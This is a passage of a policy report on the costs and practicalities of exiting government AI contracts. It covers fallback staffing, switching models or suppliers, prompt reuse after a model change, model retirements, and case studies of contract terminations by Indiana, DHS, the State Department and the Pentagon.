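| Arrangement | Main extra cost | Speed of exit | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process at reduced scale | Officers whom the software would otherwise replace | At once for urgent claims, months for all claims | A backlog while the agency hires and trains |
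| Two suppliers in parallel | A second fee and a second set of connections | Days or weeks, if the other supplier has capacity | Both may use the same underlying model |
| Common interface to several models | Engineers, and tests of each model | Days to change the model, weeks to retest | Doesn't replace the software around the model |
| Open-weight model run by the agency | Computers and specialist staff | Days if it is already running, months if not | The agency has to maintain it |

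The common interface is probably the cheapest of these options and a full second supplier the most expensive, but each protects against different failures. If the supplier goes bankrupt or doubles its price, switching to another supplier or model is quicker than hiring officers. If the claims software misses its threshold because AI can't yet read medical evidence well enough, a second supplier or model will probably fail too, and only officers can take over. Keeping the old process therefore matters most when the AI is unproven.

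A common interface between the agency's software and the models lets engineers change models without rewriting the rest of the software. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes coding tools that reach more than 100 models through one such product, LiteLLM, but then depend on LiteLLM to keep its connections current. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) found a similar trade-off at Volvo, which uses AI to test its cars' screens. When Volvo maintains all the software around the model, it has to revise that software for each new generation of models. With a ready-made product, the vendor does most of that work, but Volvo depends on another supplier.

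Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so no supplier can withdraw a copy the agency already has. The agency still needs computers, engineers and security approval. It should also check its contract terms, since Will reported that companies had warned that GSA's June draft clause could exclude open-source AI.

### How long switching has taken

The best public evidence on switching times comes from a political dispute rather than a case where a system underperformed. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

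The State Department had moved its chatbot, StateChat, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by early March. Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had one week to change models. The department could switch quickly, but it had to accept a model with older information. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, over a year earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

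The Pentagon took much longer. In mid-March, its chief AI officer said it would need more than a month just to start moving off Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Maven, the targeting program in Section 1, had moved months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

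Most of that time probably went into the systems around the model. A source close to Palantir, which runs Maven's software, told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But staff had to disconnect each integration separately, any replacement needed security approval, and users had to learn a new model's mistakes.

Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has an interest in saying so, and there seems to be no public test comparing performance before and after, and no public cost figure. Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

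### Reusing prompts with a new model

Companies that have moved applications between models report small average losses from keeping the old prompts. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of Tursio, which sells software that turns questions into database searches. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models sometimes invented column names or misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date. Rewriting the prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%, but the engineers had used the failures to guide the rewriting, so the prompts might do less well on new questions. They also built a further set of 110 questions for testing future moves.

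Verint, which sells customer-service software, had an easier time replacing Claude 3 Haiku, an older model nearing retirement, in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that the old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on other models, and that their attempts to adapt it brought no clear improvement. They chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, as the main replacement. Its accuracy was about ten percentage points higher on the company's own questions and six points higher on a public set, and it cost less.

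The choice still took careful testing. Two of the eleven candidates, both open-weight models from OpenAI, couldn't keep to the output format that Verint's software needed. Casey and colleagues also checked their automated graders against human grades for 146 answers. The best grader accepted an estimated 38% of wrong answers to the company's own questions, although the sample was small. An agency that lets one AI model grade another needs its officers to run a similar check.

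Experiments with prompts tuned closely to one model give less reassuring results:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved such prompts between 11 models and found that accuracy on a language-reasoning test fell by 1.4% on average.
- *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports average gains of 3.5 points from a model's own prompt and 1.3 points from another model's.
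- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt that helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse.

A small average change can also hide many new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Under one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right, and Llama 3 got 21.8% wrong of those that Llama 3.1 had got right. An agency that returns to its earlier supplier therefore has to retest as well. Wilkinson reported that GSA was offering federal agencies Claude again in October 2026, so some may face this situation.

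Suppose the old model decides 900 of 1,000 claims correctly and the new one gets 6.7% of those wrong, which is about 60 new errors. If the new model also corrects 80 of the old one's 100 errors, its accuracy rises to 92%, but officers who have learned where the old model fails may miss the new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no universal signal predicts which cases a model will newly get wrong after an update, so the agency has to look for such errors on its own claims.

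The agency can begin by running both models on the same claims and having officers examine the ones where they disagree. If each claim has only two possible answers, the models disagree on 140 of the 1,000, which would take about 70 hours to examine at half an hour each. If one model is right on 80 of these and the other on 60, the difference could easily be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Both models can also be wrong on the same claim, so the agency then needs the 150 fresh claims from Section 7 to check the new model against the contract's threshold. For important individual claims, it can repeat the question to tell a lasting change from random variation, as *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) did 50 times per model.

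### When the supplier retires the model

An agency may have to switch even if it is happy with its system, because AI companies regularly shut down old models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and Anthropic at least 60 days, but notice for preview versions can be as short as two weeks. Verint has had to replace models about once a year. Sixty days is enough time to retest the claims software, but not to complete a security review that takes months.

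In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied 3,933 code changes that public software projects made in response to model shutdowns. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the real changes came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of these late changes were clearly repairs to working products, and some of the other projects may have been idle rather than broken.

Longer notice seems to help. Only 13% of projects were late when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, compared with 86% to 97% for three Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice. But 97% were also late for an OpenAI model with six months' notice, and moving off the service with a year's notice required a larger rewrite, which may have led developers to plan. Most of these developers probably had no contract manager or duty to keep a public service running, so the percentages are a poor forecast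 for agencies.

The amount of work depended on how the project used the model. The median change added six lines of code where the project only sent prompts, 155 where it also searched documents, and 693 where it used a tuned model. Projects that already had a common interface were late about as often as those without one, 70% of the time compared with 72%. They also added more lines, 20 compared with eight, perhaps because they were more complex, although Kim argues that the interface made the repair smaller.

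About 8% of the real changes involved a failure that the software hid from users. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Claims software could fail in the same way by sending every claim to the slow queue, so it should raise an alarm when the model doesn't respond.

Governments can also cause a shutdown. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would disable its two top models for all customers after a US export-control order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). An agency that had tested a second supplier's model could have kept working.

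### Shared platforms, smaller contracts and in-house staff

GSA's USAi platform gives federal agencies a single connection to several suppliers' models. Its console lets them compare models, create their own tests and track costs, according to FedTech (2025). The benefits agency could store its test claims there and try each new model on them before it needed a replacement. That would help it replace the model inside its claims software, but not the software itself.

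USAi may not be a permanent fallback. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop's audience at an industry event that GSA did not want to be in this business long term and expected the market to take over. The free trial has ended, and GSA says on USAi's website that it will offer a paid service, but it has not yet announced the rates.

Modular contracting also reduces dependence, by splitting a large purchase into smaller contracts for parts that work together. The benefits agency might buy the document reader, the AI model and the link to the payment system separately, so it could replace one and keep the others. A 1996 US law encouraged this approach, as did 18F, a software team that GSA closed in 2025. 18F's *Why we love modular contracting* (2019) argues that it leaves more than one supplier familiar with the system, but only if the agency plans from the start how the parts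 will connect. Current and former federal employees now keep 18F's *De-risking Government Technology Guide* on an unofficial website.

Someone at the agency has to make the parts work together. In a post copied by Code Climate (2017), 18F warned that agencies become dependent when they hand key technical decisions to a contractor, and said the government should set the product's direction itself. For the claims software, this might take a product manager, an engineer and an evaluator, who would cost perhaps $450,000 a year, about a ninth of the $4 million fee. That would be far too much for the typical state AI contract, which is worth roughly $140,000 a year, so smaller agencies would need to share such a team.

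### Whether a fallback cancels the savings

Agencies often buy AI to save on staff, and keeping enough staff for a complete fallback defeats that purpose. Suppose an agency used 300 officers, each costing $100,000 a year, to decide claims, and would need only 180 with software that works. Cutting the other 120 jobs would save $12 million a year, or $8 million after the supplier's $4 million fee. If the agency keeps all 300 officers, it saves nothing and still pays the fee.

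A partial fallback is much cheaper. If officers decide one claim in ten without the software, the agency needs 192 officers and gives up $1.2 million a year, 15% of its net saving. The officers take turns deciding these claims, so they all stay in practice. If the software stopped, they could still decide about 6,400 claims a month, enough to handle the urgent ones while the agency recruited. A one-day drill with the software switched off would delay about 170 claims.

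This partial fallback costs even less if the software fails, because there are fewer savings to give up. If the software has a 40% chance of success, as in Section 2, the fallback's expected cost in the first year is $0.6 million, and it protects a right to leave worth $3.6 million.

Keeping all 300 officers for the whole first year would cost $6 million on average, more than the right to leave is worth. Keeping them for a three-month trial would cost about $1.5 million. An agency can reasonably keep everyone until the software passes the trial, then reduce the number in steps.

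Once the software has been shown to work well, the agency should keep paying for a fallback only if the yearly chance of losing the software, multiplied by the harm the fallback would prevent, exceeds the fallback's yearly cost. If the reserve of practised officers costs $1.2 million a year and would prevent $10 million of damage in a sudden loss, it is worth keeping when the chance of such a loss is above 12% a year. The damage estimate should include harm to the public, which varies a lot between functions.

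| Function | Effect of an interruption | Fallback worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Office chatbot | Staff write their own drafts | None, or another model on a shared platform |
| Summaries of case files | Work slows down | Saved test cases and a common interface |
| Disability claims software | People wait longer for income | Officers who decide a tenth of claims unaided, and a tested second model |
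| Benefit payments or hospital records | Serious harm within hours or days | A complete alternative, with regular drills |

For payments or hospital records, installing the new system site by site, as in Section 4, holds down the cost of a complete alternative.

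## What happened when governments cancelled contracts

An agency that cancels a contract has to pay what it owes the supplier and may have to defend the decision in court, even if it has a fallback in place. Indiana cancelled a welfare contract with IBM in 2009, and the resulting lawsuits lasted almost ten years. US federal agencies have recently cancelled contracts much faster and in far greater numbers, but rarely because a supplier performed badly.

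### Indiana and IBM

Indiana hired IBM to modernise how the state decided who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. The state ended the ten-year, $1.3 billion contract after less than three years, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016).

The state and CMS, which oversees Medicaid, demanded corrections from IBM, and a formal plan for making them was in place by July 2009, according to Midpage, a site that summarises court cases. In October the state terminated the contract for cause, alleging repeated failures of quality and timeliness.

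Indiana and IBM then sued each other, Indiana for $170 million and IBM for more than $52 million, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*. IBM argued that the economic downturn and the floods of 2008 had affected its work. The Court of Appeals later responded that IBM had passed up opportunities to adjust the contract.

IBM initially won in court. In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, ruled that Indiana owed the company $52 million in total, according to Law360 (2012). Dreyer wrote, "Neither party deserves to win this case." He accepted that IBM had performed poorly in some respects, but ruled that the state had not proved a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract.

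The Court of Appeals disagreed about the breach, and so did the state's Supreme Court in 2016. A second trial judge then set IBM's damages at $128 million, minus nearly $50 million that Indiana owed IBM. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2019, with one justice dissenting in part. IBM had to pay more than $70 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019).

The contract contained detailed performance standards and set damages for missing some of them. But the state could terminate for cause only if a breach was material "considering this Agreement as a whole". Missing a particular standard was therefore not automatically grounds for termination. Judges had to weigh IBM's failures against everything it had done well, and they reached opposite conclusions from the same record.

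Indiana's dispute with IBM is the best evidence for Section 9's advice to name a missed accuracy threshold as a ground for termination. If the contract had allowed termination after, say, three consecutive months of late decisions on benefits, the courts would mostly have had to check whether that had happened. IBM could still have disputed the measurements or blamed the floods, but the case would have been much narrower.

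Indiana won but still owed IBM assignment and equipment fees (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019), which are essentially the price of taking over IBM's subcontracts and keeping its equipment. An AI buyer can agree on such prices before signing, as it can for the continued service discussed in Section 4.

The state's net award was about 6% of the contract's value, before subtracting its own legal costs. At 5% annual interest, $78 million received ten years late was worth about $48 million at the time of the termination. Still, Indiana did much better than England's Department of Health when it ended Fujitsu's contract. Indiana had also ended its contract before the litigation began, so it did not have to keep IBM in charge of its welfare system while the courts decided the case.

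### Homeland Security's missing savings

In early 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and end those that were wasteful or conflicted with the administration's policies. Agencies worked with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary cost-cutting body. By the end of September, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had used terminations for convenience to end all or part of 438 contracts. It put the potential savings at $10.5 billion.

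GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, published in September 2026, found that most of these savings were doubtful. By March 2026, DHS had reduced its commitments on the 438 contracts by a net $92 million. It had taken back $249 million but committed another $157 million for things like settlements and work that continued under partly cancelled contracts.

The $10.5 billion is the most that DHS could have spent, including on option periods it might have declined. The $92 million covers only money already committed, so it leaves out future spending that DHS may avoid.

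The bigger problem is that about 95% of the $10.5 billion came from 30 IT contracts due to run until 2034, and DHS still needed the IT. In the 2025 financial year alone, DHS spent $1.7 billion on the same needs through other government contracts. Nobody knows yet whether buying through those contracts will be cheaper.

The same accounting could mislead an AI buyer, as in the claims software example. If the agency drops the failed system after the first of five years, it avoids $16 million in fees and could announce that as the saving. But it also gives up $8 million in benefits and pays $2 million to leave the contract, so it gains $6 million. If it then buys a replacement, it has to include that in the calculation too.

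Some of DHS's cuts were sensible, but even a sensible cut saves very little when it comes late. FEMA reduced a contract for housing support after Tropical Storm Helene because the work had stabilised, and took back $8.4 million of the $26.6 million committed. Customs and Border Protection ended a contract for staff to process migrants in Del Rio, Texas, after it closed the facilities they worked in. By then it had committed $194 million, and it took back only about $211,000.

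Other agencies also overstated their savings. The Department of Veterans Affairs first reported a figure of $120.9 billion, but the contracts it ended were worth $1.1 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings from cancelling a military health contract that had not been cancelled (Defense News, 2026).

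### The State Department's paperwork

The State Department reviewed 5,578 contracts in about two months in 2025 and ended 178 domestic ones in the first half of the year. Its inspector general later examined 30 of these, worth $173.9 million. The auditors found numerous mistakes, according to *State Department's push to cancel hundreds of contracts left behind a trail* (Newhouse, 2026). The reported findings are about procedure and include no estimate of savings.

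Bureaucracy Times' *Nobody Asked the Contractors to Return the Laptops* (2026) reports that 25 of the 30 suppliers got inadequate written notice, and that the department couldn't show that seven of them had received any formal notice. Sixteen notices cited the wrong rule. Twenty-five contracts needed a settlement agreement signed by both sides, but the department could produce a signed agreement for only one. The department also ended two contracts even though the responsible official had decided to reduce the work instead.

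On ten contracts, the department's documents gave two different end dates, in one case 59 days apart. For the claims software, a gap that long would put about $650,000 of fees in dispute.

The department also lost track of property. Key inventory records were unavailable for nine of the eleven contracts that involved equipment or supplies. On four contracts, nobody checked whether the suppliers had returned government laptops and phones. A government that cancels an AI contract has to recover assets such as case records, tuned models and log-in credentials, which are much easier to copy or lose than a laptop.

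Haste explains a lot of this. One contracting officer was responsible for carrying out all the terminations, and another official learned from a supplier that the contract had ended. But the State Department had made similar mistakes before. After the US suspended operations in Afghanistan, its inspector general made 12 recommendations on finding and ending contracts that were no longer needed.

These cancellations were mass cost-cutting exercises, so they are poor evidence of what it costs to leave a system that underperforms. Officials mostly asked whether a contract was essential, not whether the supplier had met its targets. An agency leaving one failed AI system would also have more time to prepare. But the federal cancellations show that the legal power to terminate achieves little without someone to plan the replacement, keep the records and count the costs.

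### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with Claude, not how well it worked. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, and Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions.

President Trump's February 2026 order to drop Anthropic (see Section 10) gave the Pentagon six months to comply. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon also told military contractors that they couldn't do even unrelated business with Anthropic.

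*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) reports the Pentagon's argument that it shouldn't have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a serious argument, since a commander can't stop to renegotiate a licence during an operation. Anthropic argued that a supplier may refuse to sell for certain uses, and that the government was punishing the company for refusing and for publicly criticising the government.

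The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in Northern California struck down the measures, calling Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, though one judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Washington court doesn't hear appeals from California, so its ruling did not directly overturn Judge Lin's. Anthropic said it was considering its options.

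By then the Pentagon had nearly finished moving off Claude. It completed the move by early October, about a month after the deadline. Civilian agencies can now buy Claude again through GSA.

The removal shows that even a very large buyer can replace an AI supplier in about seven months if it has to. Whether this was worth doing is unclear, because neither the cost nor the effect on the work is public. The removal also suggests that an agency rarely needs extraordinary powers to drop a supplier. The Pentagon would keep its ordinary right to buy from someone else even if the legal dispute over the label lasted for years.

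### Waste and misuse

A strong power to cancel contracts can waste money when officials end a contract for something they still need, as happened at DHS. Officials can also use that power to reward or punish suppliers. In Indiana, the first judge thought the record contained too much evidence of political factors, although the higher courts still found that IBM had failed.

A government can legitimately end or reduce a contract for reasons unrelated to performance. FEMA was right to pay for less housing support when fewer people needed it. Ending a contract becomes misuse when the stated reason isn't the real one, or when the government also tries to damage the supplier's other business.

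Suppliers will charge for this risk. The supplier in Section 2 that is 90% sure of passing the test would break even at about $4.05 million a year. If it also sees a 10% chance each year that the agency will cancel for an unrelated reason, it needs about $4.19 million to break even. An agency that never wanted the power to cancel for unrelated reasons gets nothing for the extra $140,000 a year. Suppliers that fear retaliation may also be less willing to tell an agency what their product shouldn't be used for, which a careful buyer would want to know.

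Agencies can avoid some disputes by agreeing on permitted uses with suppliers before awarding a contract. If a supplier won't allow a use that the agency is likely to need, the agency can still choose another bidder.

### What safeguards cost in delay

Safeguards slow every exit, including justified ones. Claims software that has failed costs $2 million a year more than it yields, or roughly $40,000 a week. The delays below are rough estimates for an agency that already has an independent test result.

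| Safeguard | Delay | Cost if the software has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | One week | $40,000 |
| One chance to fix the fault, with a retest | Three months | $500,000 |
| Review by an official outside the project | Two weeks | $80,000 |
| Transition money set aside at signing | None | None |
| Transition money requested at the time of exit | Up to a year | Up to $2 million |

The first three safeguards together cost about $620,000. Wrongly dropping a working system costs $34 million in the same example, so they are worth having if they prevent a mistaken exit about once in every 55 cases. For a chatbot that costs a few thousand dollars a year, a short written note is probably enough.

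Written findings should state the reason for leaving, the evidence, who will do the work next and what that will cost. The last two would have shown that much of the saving DHS claimed was money spent under another contract. The State Department OIG has recommended guidance on termination files that includes a checklist of required documents. An official with a hidden motive can still write a plausible excuse, but inventing a failing score is much harder when an outside evaluator holds the results.

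A supplier's right to fix the fault is by far the slowest of the three, but it makes sense when a repair is realistic. It should end after one retest, or the supplier can use it to stall. It doesn't help when the agency is leaving because it no longer needs the work or has found a better product.

Independent review needs a reviewer who doesn't share the goals of the people proposing the exit. DHS required its deputy secretary to approve every termination for about a year, and still published the $10.5 billion figure. Review can also cause delay. From June 2025, the DHS secretary personally reviewed every spending commitment of $100,000 or more, and offices had to allow at least five days. Procurement officials told GAO that the rule gave senior leaders a better view of spending but delayed some of it. Within ten months, a new secretary replaced the rule with a requirement that the deputy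 secretary review contracts above $25 million.

An agency could similarly reserve outside review for expensive or essential systems and give the reviewer two weeks to answer. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the exit should go ahead. Otherwise a reviewer who wants to protect the project can block the exit by doing nothing.

Transition funding is the best of these safeguards because it can make an exit faster. If the benefits agency sets aside $2 million when it signs the contract, it can start retraining officers and moving data the day it decides to leave. Unspent money is easy to cut, so the agency may need the budget office to hold it.

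None of these steps should keep a harmful system running. If the claims software starts rejecting people who are plainly entitled to benefits, the agency should switch it off that day, give the work to its officers and complete the review afterwards, much as Michigan did with its automatic fraud decisions. Switching off a system that works is also expensive, so the agency should use immediate shutdown only for real harm and the slower process for ordinary underperformance.
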